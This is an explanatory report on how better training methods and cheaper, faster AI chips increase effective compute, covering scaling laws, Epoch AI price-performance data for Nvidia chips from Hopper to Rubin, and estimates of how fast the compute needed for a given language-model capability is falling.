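# How algorithmic efficiency and faster chips drive the pace of AI progress, and why industry struggles to plan for it

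## What does it mean for AI to become more efficient?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by running enormous quantities of text or other data through the program, and the amount of calculation this takes is one of the better predictors of how capable the system will be. AI becomes more efficient when the same capability takes fewer resources, or when the same resources yield more capability. These resources may be calculations, chips or money, and people sometimes disagree about the pace of AI only because they are measuring different resources.

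AI becomes more efficient when a dollar buys more calculations or when the same number of calculations produces better performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the relationship between investment and performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance p. Better chips improve f_h by raising price-performance, the chip performance that a dollar of purchase price buys. Better training methods improve f_a. A company that doubles its budget will probably get a better model, but this isn't an efficiency gain because it raises i without changing either function.

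### Training, inference and the FLOP

Training produces a model, and inference runs the trained model to answer requests. The computation in both is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it, while chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

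Language models handle text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb that researchers still use. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes about another 4N FLOP, for a total of about 6N per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOP.

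Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros). The model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, so its training took as much computation as about four billion such answers. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a summary of an assessment by more than 100 experts.

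*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how improvements increasingly come from post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training (pre-training), and from letting a model use more computing while it works out an answer. A count of training FLOP leaves out the computing used to produce answers, which can now provide some of a model's capability.

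### The scaling curve, and how a better method moves it

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its training compute, size and data. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, a number that rises when a model gives low probability to the words that actually come next, so lower is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the basic form, which for compute C amounts to:

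loss = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can push the loss below, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an α of about 0.05. With that exponent, doubling the compute cuts the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^20).

The formula is fitted to experiments and may not hold outside the range they covered. Kaplan and colleagues also used their fits to advise developers on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data, but their advice favoured large models too heavily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolation from the early stages of training runs. Loss is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Pilz and colleagues note that loss improves continuously, while abilities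 such as solving a coding problem may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses round numbers to illustrate how performance rises with training cost. In its example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%, so each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points. Now suppose someone finds a method that needs half the compute for the same results. The table shows the effect, filling in the points between Amodei's by assuming a straight line on a logarithmic cost scale.

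| Training cost | Tasks solved, old method | Tasks solved, new method |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 34% | 40% |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% |
| $50 million | 54% | 60% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% |

Someone who wants 40% now pays $5 million instead of $10 million. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more organisations can afford a given level of performance. Someone who keeps spending $10 million gets 46%, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from the same leftward shift of the curve. Amodei expects companies to put the whole saving back into training almost every time, because a smarter model is worth so much to them.

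Chinchilla shows how developers can make AI more efficient by dividing the same compute differently between model size and training data, without a faster chip or a new kind of network. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concludes from over 400 training runs that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data. The researchers then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the new rule cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four in the largest models of the time.

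### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields. To measure improvements in it, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If an improvement raises the performance of a model trained the old way with compute C, and the old method would have needed an estimated compute C′ to reach the same performance, the gain is C′/C.

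Effective compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the method's gain over a chosen reference method. If a new method has a gain of 3 over an old one and a developer uses it to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, the model performs like one trained with the old method on 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips still perform only 10^24 operations, and the electricity bill is based on that number.

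C′ is usually an estimate, because people rarely spend three times the money to train an outdated model for comparison. Hernandez and Brown (2020) warn in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that such comparisons sometimes yield an astronomical number without much meaning. They suggest, for example, that scaling up an early game-playing method until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more.

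The size of an efficiency gain also depends on the task and on the amount of compute used. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, InstructGPT, a technique for training models to follow human instructions, has a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many other language tests. To account for scale, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function f(C), where the new method matches the old one's performance at compute C while using only C/f(C). If f(C) changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a claim like "three times more efficient" is incomplete without a scale, such as "at 10^24 FLOP".

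The word "algorithmic" can be misleading. Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the usual measurements also include gains from better training data, which may account for most of the total.

### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run, or more capable

"AI is getting more efficient" can mean that training a fixed capability takes less compute, that running it costs less, or, more loosely, that the best capability available at any cost has improved. These often improve together. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same training compute, and because it had a quarter of the parameters, it also needed about a quarter of the FLOP per token to run. But they can also change independently, or even in opposite directions.

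A hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens would take the same training compute as Chinchilla under the 6ND rule, but would cost a tenth as much per token to run. It would be badly overtrained by the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and its loss should be higher than Chinchilla's. A developer with many customers may still prefer it. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the Chinchilla rule only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget; developers depart from it on purpose to get small models that are cheap to serve.

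The opposite trade, in which a model needs less training compute but costs more to run, is common too. Davidson and colleagues estimate that asking a model to reason step by step improves its results on many tests as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would. This requires no extra training, but makes each answer about ten times as expensive. Having a second program choose the best of 100 candidate solutions is worth a more than 26-fold increase in training compute on a mathematics test, at about 200 times the running cost. These are large efficiency gains when measured by training compute, but they raise the customer's bill.

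Efficiency also differs from the best capability available at any cost. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the organisation's capability index in September 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. These scores don't measure what either model cost to train or run. Performance on a task can also reach its ceiling while costs keep falling. Pilz and colleagues observe that programs that recognise handwritten digits have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further savings there don't noticeably improve performance.

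Distillation is the training of a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. It speeds up catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some earlier model already had, but it does not advance the frontier. Ho gives the example of a world in which the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation could reproduce the resulting model's abilities with less compute, but it would not let anyone spend 10^25 FLOP and get beyond them, because there is no stronger model to learn from. Measurements of catch-up progress start only once a capability exists, so they miss efficiency gains made in first reaching it. Hernandez and Brown measured how much the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell over time, and their figure leaves out any compute AlexNet itself saved over its predecessors. They think this omission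 makes their estimate too low.

### Reading growth rates

Researchers report the same trend as a yearly factor, a percentage or a doubling time, and these can leave very different impressions. A yearly factor of F means growth of (F − 1) × 100%, so tripling is 200% growth and a fivefold increase is 400%. A doubling time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T). Halving the compute needed is equivalent to doubling the effective compute (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022), so halving times convert the same way.

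| Doubling time of effective compute | Factor per year | Growth per year | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 41% | 29% |
| 12 months | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 183% | 65% |
| 7.6 months | 3 | 200% | 67% |
| 5.2 months | 5 | 400% | 80% |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 900% | 90% |

The percentages in the last column can never reach 100%, so a claim that AI needs "300% less compute" makes no sense; the speaker probably means a fourfold gain, or possibly a threefold one. Doubling times can also make uncertainty look smaller than it is. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time for language models of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold per year, or about 20-fold to 4,000-fold over five years.

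When several things improve at once, their gains multiply. Hernandez and Brown estimate that compute for the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while efficiency improved 25-fold. Each operation therefore did 25 times as much, and effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, an estimate they call speculative. The logarithms of the two factors add (5.48 + 1.40 = 6.88, and 10^6.88 is about 7.5 million), so researchers draw these trends on logarithmic charts, where steady growth is a straight line and the slopes can be summed. Ho and colleagues combine two doubling times, T₁ and T₂, as 1/(1/T₁ + 1/T₂), so two trends that each double every 12 months together double every 6 months.

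Adding percentage growth rates works reasonably well when the rates are small but not when they are large. If chip price-performance doubles every two years (41% a year) and training methods improve threefold each year (200%), the combined growth is 324% a year, while addition gives 241%. Multiplying the two factors works only if neither affects the other, which isn't true when gains depend on scale. Multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute by a chip trend would also count better chips twice, because that growth already includes them as well as bigger budgets.

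Growth in spending is the easiest thing to mistake for growth in efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies growth in training compute of 4.5 times a year by a threefold algorithmic gain, and concludes that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. Much of the growth in training compute comes from larger budgets. Without that budget growth, better chips and methods give something like the fourfold rate above, though the published estimates of the algorithmic part that Ho collected range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

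This report examines the claim that the combined gains reach several hundred percent a year and that the industry cannot plan at that speed. Planning is hard at such rates because of lead time, the delay between committing to new capacity and being able to use it. Over a three-year lead time, a fourfold yearly gain multiplies the effective compute per dollar by 64, while a twofold gain multiplies it by 8. A company has to sign the contracts before it knows which of the two it will get.

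## How fast are AI chips improving?

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia, which receives most of the money spent on AI chips, advertises much larger gains, including an improvement of up to 50 times over its 2022 chips. The figures differ mostly because Nvidia and Epoch measure different things.

### Where the gains come from

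Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. All these chips calculate with tiny electrical switches called transistors, and manufacturers keep finding ways to fit more of them on a chip. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) finds that speed at 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits (bits), has grown 36% a year. Rahman attributes this growth to higher transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI.

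Specialised designs help because most of the computation in AI models is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n × n grids takes about 2n³ operations, but the chip has to load only 2n² numbers. For n = 4, that is about 128 operations on 32 numbers, and for n = 16, about 8,192 operations on 512 numbers. Nvidia's GPUs contain circuits called tensor cores that multiply small grids in a single instruction, so a smaller share of the chip's work is fetching instructions and data.

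Chips also gain speed from narrower number formats. Early AI models mostly used 32-bit numbers, and chips now offer 16, 8 and even 4 bits. Narrower numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second each time the width halves. They are also less precise. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so formats such as Nvidia's NVFP4 add a scaling factor shared by a small group of numbers. Epoch AI has estimated that raw operations per second grow by only about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and narrower formats add to this. Rahman finds growth close to 36% a year even in 32-bit arithmetic, so it isn't clear how much each cause contributes.

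Faster arithmetic helps little if the chip is waiting for data. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, like Chinchilla, and stores each in 8 bits, for a total of 70 gigabytes (GB). To write one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 GB. If its memory delivers 7,000 GB per second, this takes 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 140 billion operations, which a chip running at 2 × 10^15 operations per second finishes in 0.07 milliseconds. Operators reduce the idle time by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them. Faster memory also shortens the wait, as do 4-bit parameters, which halve the amount of data to read.

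The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across many chips that constantly exchange results. According to the electronics site ALLPCB, Nvidia's NVLink connection on the H100 chip carries about seven times as much data as PCIe 5.0, a standard connection inside computers. Fast links are particularly important for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Different chips can hold different groups of parameters, called "experts", but the chips then have to pass tokens to one another quickly.

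### Nvidia's releases from Hopper to Rubin

Nvidia now aims to release a new or upgraded generation about once a year.

| Generation | First sales | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Autumn 2022 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| Blackwell (GB200) | Late 2024 | 4-bit arithmetic; fast links between 72 GPUs in one rack |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Spring 2025 | 1.5 times the 4-bit speed; 288 GB of memory per GPU, up from 186 GB |
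| Rubin (VR200) | August–October 2026 | An advertised 50 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second; a new companion processor, Vera |

The actual gaps between Nvidia's chip releases have been uneven, at over two years, then about six months, then more than a year. According to VectorShift's summary of an Nvidia earnings call, Hopper was in its 13th quarter of sales in autumn 2025 and brought in only about $2 billion a quarter. Epoch estimates that buyers spent $7.7 billion on the GB200 in the last quarter of 2024, and $9.4 billion on the GB300 two quarters later.

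In August 2026, Nvidia said Rubin was in full production. Rubin then generated nearly $20 billion in revenue in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers got Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time Blackwell took.

Early speed tests suggest that Rubin is roughly twice as fast as the GB300. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a system with 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300 at running the language model DeepSeek R1. MLPerf is a set of standard tests organised by the industry group MLCommons.

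### Price-performance of the chips that companies bought

A new chip changes what the industry's money buys only once companies buy it in large numbers. Epoch therefore calculates price-performance from the chips sold in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i sold)

Performance here means the peak speed on the chip's specification sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which gives bit-operations per second. For price, Epoch uses what buyers paid for the chip, excluding the rest of the server, rather than rental prices. Suppose buyers spend $1 billion in a quarter on H100s, which score 1, and $3 billion on GB300s, which score 2.33. The average weighted by spending is (1 × 1 + 3 × 2.33)/4, or about 2.0.

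The data cover 24 chips from 2023 to 2025, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Average performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. An exponential fit to all 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

The growth was uneven, however. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to Hopper chips, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The averages below are based on Epoch's quarterly figures.

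| Quarter | Share of spending on Blackwell | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Because of the jump in the middle, the yearly growth rate depends on how one calculates it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. Some of the rise also didn't come from better technology. The H100's own score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 because Nvidia's price fell from about $30,000 to $26,000 while prices in general rose. The average also went up because sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China under US export rules and that scored only 0.32, fell to almost nothing during 2025. Leaving out the H20 lowers the growth between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025 only slightly, from 2.2-fold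 to 2.1-fold.

Epoch's longer comparison gives a similar rate. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A fixed budget therefore buys about 37 times as much performance as it did nine years earlier, which is again a gain of about 49% a year. Performance per chip grew much faster, at about 80% a year, partly because Nvidia now sells bigger and more expensive chips.

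It is hard to say from the long-run record whether chips have started improving faster. In an earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that FLOP per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or 33% growth a year. For GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or 40% a year. The study also found that "Huang's law", Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, greatly overstated the trend. These older figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, so they aren't strictly comparable with the new ones. Still, 40% is within the new study's confidence interval, and three years of data that include one big product launch are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

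### Why vendors report larger gains

Nvidia's headline numbers are larger partly because of number formats. If a chip does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and its successor does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a vendor can truthfully report that speed has doubled. Epoch multiplies the operations by their bit width and gets 8,000 trillion bit-operations per second for both chips, so it counts no gain.

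The measured gain from Hopper to Blackwell depends on whether we adjust for the width of the number format. By Epoch's count, which does adjust for width, Blackwell's GB200 scored 1.76 times as much per dollar as Hopper's H100 at the end of 2025. But the H100's narrowest fast format is 8 bits and the GB200's is 4, so if we ignore width, the GB200 does 1.76 × 8/4, or about 3.5, times as many operations per dollar.

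The fairer count depends on whether the model works with 4-bit numbers. If it answers just as well with them, the customer gets twice as much from the narrower format, and Epoch's method doesn't count this gain. If training the model needs 8 or 16 bits, the vendor's number includes speed that the developer can't use. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that advanced Hopper chips achieve about 70% of Blackwell's price-performance for training, which makes Blackwell only about 1.4 times as good.

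Number formats can't explain the largest claims, which compare whole systems on particular jobs:

- Nvidia says that a GB200 rack runs the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking up to 10 times as fast as its previous generation. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs Supercharge MoE AI, Boosting Performance Up to 10X* points out that the older H200 machines are certainly not a tenth as fast on specifications alone, and credits larger memory, quicker links and a design suited to mixture-of-experts models.
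- On a test of how many coding agents a system can serve at once, Nvidia reports up to 20 times as many per megawatt for the GB300 as for the H200.
- IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) relays the largest claim, that the GB300 produces up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper and cuts the cost per token 35-fold.

The biggest savings, which the "up to" figure describes, appear when users need very fast replies, because an older system can then serve only a few people at a time. As an invented example, an old system might serve 100 users at a relaxed speed and a new one 400, a fourfold gain. If every user needs much faster replies, the old system might serve 2 and the new one 80, a 40-fold gain with the same two systems.

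These comparisons also include gains from better software. Nvidia says one of its software libraries alone made the GB200 up to five times faster within four months on jobs that need quick replies. Buyers benefit either way, but not all of the gain comes from improvements in the chip.

Jason Li of Epoch has tried to measure this kind of work more independently, using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). The index models an AI agent that carries 262,000 tokens of earlier text and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, so the chip must read a lot of data for relatively little calculation. On this index, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, and Rubin has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*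 (2026), a Russian report on the results.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li adds up the capacity of all AI chips sold and finds that it grew 4.6-fold on an index of inference capacity but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of that growth probably came from more chips. The difference between the two figures reflects gains that arithmetic capacity doesn't measure, and it may shrink because the step from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large for inference.

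### Peak speed, achieved speed and price

Specification sheets give the speed a chip would reach if its arithmetic circuits were never idle, but real jobs run slower. Li's index accounts for memory and links, yet it still overestimated speed in one check, where the GB300 ran the Kimi K3 model at about half the predicted rate. The GB300's eightfold advantage over the H200 holds if the H200 falls short by the same proportion, but drops to fourfold if the H200 runs at its predicted rate.

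The two versions of Blackwell show the gap between advertised and measured gains more directly. The GB300's advertised 4-bit speed is 1.5 times the GB200's. Nvidia's benchmark page, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, lists the following MLPerf speeds per GPU.

| Model | GB200 (tokens per second) | GB300 (tokens per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 6,752 | 8,661 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 215 | 271 | 26% |
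| gpt-oss 120B | 12,216 | 14,530 | 19% |

The gain per dollar is even smaller. Epoch scores the GB300 32% higher than the GB200 per dollar, which implies a price about 14% higher if its performance is 1.5 times as high. Adjusting the measured speedups for that price difference leaves a gain of only 5% to 13% per dollar on these three models. Jobs with very long inputs may benefit more, and Nvidia claims up to 1.5 times lower cost per token for them.

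Better software can also raise a chip's achieved speed after purchase. In the latest MLPerf training tests, it improved Nvidia's results by 20% to 85% and AMD's by about 20% on the same hardware, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Epoch's measure excludes these gains because it gives each chip a fixed peak speed. But memory can limit achieved speed, and ALLPCB reports that it has improved more slowly than arithmetic, a problem engineers call the memory wall. If this continues, chips will spend more of their time waiting for data unless designers or programmers find ways to reuse it.

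A chip's price matters as much as its speed, and it depends on Nvidia's profits as well as its engineering. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, of 73.4% in the autumn of 2025 and 74.8% a year later. A chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100 at a 75% margin and $50 at a 50% margin, so stronger competition could double price-performance without any technical progress. For now, component costs are putting upward pressure on prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% because it is absorbing higher component costs on existing orders, and that it plans new prices in its next fiscal year to recover some of them.

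Margins also make it hard to compare Nvidia's chips with Google's and Amazon's. Epoch prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, compared with 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300. If Nvidia earned its company-wide margin on the GB300, pricing that chip at cost would raise its score to nearly 9. Epoch acknowledges that its method favors the in-house chips.

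This doesn't seem to inflate the overall trend. The Nvidia chips that Epoch lists separately improved by about 46% a year between the first and last quarters, compared with 40% for all chips.

### Performance per watt

Many data centres are limited by power before money, so the useful measure for them is performance per watt. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100 reaches up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, so a site with 100 megawatts for its chips could run H100s with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP per second. Cheaper chips would not raise this limit, but replacing all the H100s with chips that are 40% more efficient would raise it by 40%.

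Operators keep many of their older chips, so their fleets improve more slowly than the best new hardware. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Each watt therefore did about a third more computing than the year before. The power needed to train the most advanced models was growing faster than efficiency, doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Even if a company's fleet did 40% more computing per watt each year, the company would still need nearly three times as much power each year to quadruple its computing.

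## How fast is the computing needed to train a given capability falling?

The computing needed to train a model to a given capability has probably fallen several-fold each year, much faster than chip performance per dollar has improved (49% a year). But published central estimates of the fall range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year.

To measure the trend, researchers need to know when each model came out, how capable it is and how much compute went into training it. Good data are scarce, according to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, because developers often keep their training compute secret and because models soon reach the top scores on any one test, so few tests cover a long period.

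### Retraining models to match AlexNet

The most direct method is to train old and new models and compare how much compute they need to reach the same score. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 model matched a 2014 model at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. That is nearly 4-fold a year, so the rate varied a lot between tasks even when measured the same way.

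Hernandez and Brown re-implemented the models, so they didn't have to guess how much compute each one used. But doing the same for today's largest models would be far too expensive. The study's main result also tracks only one level of performance, which was already outdated by the end of the period.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* covers more levels of performance by fitting a formula to results from about a hundred image models. It finds that the compute needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold drop each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the data are also consistent with the slower rate that Hernandez and Brown measured.

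### Fitting one formula to 231 language models

The most widely cited estimate for language models, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, uses the same approach. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests. For 231 of these, released between 2012 and 2023, they had all the information they needed: the date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss on standard collections of text. They then fitted variants of this formula:

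loss = A/(N × e^(nt))^α + B/(D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. If d were 0.69, for example, each token would be as effective as two after one year, because e^0.69 is about 2. The exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as the model and its dataset grow. Training compute is about 6ND, so better methods increase effective compute at the rate n + d.

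The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Using their preferred version, they estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, which people usually round to 3-fold.

The result depends on the version. Pooling the ten best versions hardly moved the central estimate of the halving time, at 7.8 months, but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. These limits correspond to yearly gains of 256-fold and 1.6-fold. Anson Ho's 2026 list of estimates for Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the study, recalculated with updated data.

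The main difficulty is separating the effects of compute and methods, because a model from 2022 usually had more compute and better methods than one from 2016. The trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, also implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed, but the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold reduction. The researchers point out that such an example is unlikely to exist, because early developers probably didn't train huge models with old methods. Epoch AI adds that the size of the gain depends on a model's scale, so the trend doesn't show how well a very small model would perform today.

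### Do developers with more data have better methods?

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. This is clearly false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the assumption can bias the result in either direction.

Suppose one developer has ten times as much data as another, and its methods also get twice as much out of each token. Its model performs as if it had 20 times as much data. Someone who assumes that both developers have the same methods will attribute the whole difference to the tenfold dataset and overestimate how much data helps. They will then attribute too much of each year's improvement to growing datasets and too little to better methods. If the developer with more data has worse methods, they will instead underestimate how much data helps and overestimate how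 fast methods are improving.

Both situations are plausible. Well-funded companies may have both the largest datasets and the best engineers, or a company with better methods may stay ahead of its competitors with less data. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with a true gain of 45% a year. The estimated gain was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much developers' methods differ.

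The note's experimental evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimates the rate of progress. When researchers keep the methods fixed and vary only the amount of data, they find that β is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the study. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would make the estimated progress about nine times slower. This would lengthen the halving time in the study's main result from 8.4 months to about six years and reduce the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to 1.1-fold.

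Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides bias. For example, Ho and colleagues generally left out the floor on the loss. Leaving it out lowers β and the fitted yearly improvement in roughly the same proportion, so the estimated rate of progress barely changes. They also report that adding a floor made little practical difference to their halving times. The ninefold correction is therefore probably too large, although the bias may be real.

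Researchers can remove part of the bias by estimating each developer's efficiency separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently.

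It is unclear from these results which way the bias runs. All the major developers were more efficient than the small ones, which suggests that studies ignoring the differences underestimate progress. But developers with larger models tended to be less efficient, which suggests that such studies overestimate it. The estimated difference was large but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

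After allowing for these differences, Mertens and colleagues find that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between their first period, centred on April 2023, and their last, centred on November 2024. This is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate, but the whole gain had appeared by the middle period. If we apply their formula to only the 122 models from major developers, the gain over the whole period is 2.2-fold, and the uncertainty range includes no gain at all.

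### Putting 38 tests on one scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine 38 tests into a single scale of capability, because each test is useful for only a short time. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score approaches 100% as its capability rises above the difficulty, or 0% as it falls below. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so the researchers can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5's at 2.65.

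They then relate a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here log is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Suppose a newer model has the same capability as an older one, but its b is higher by Δb. Then k log F_old = k log F_new + Δb, so the compute saving is F_old/F_new = exp(Δb/k).

The researchers estimate k from three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because Meta trained the four models in each family with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. The average k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. They then use this k to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor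 of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This goes some way towards meeting Whitfill's objection, because k comes from comparisons in which the methods stay the same. But it rests on only 12 models, and the answer changes a lot with the family chosen:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
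| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |

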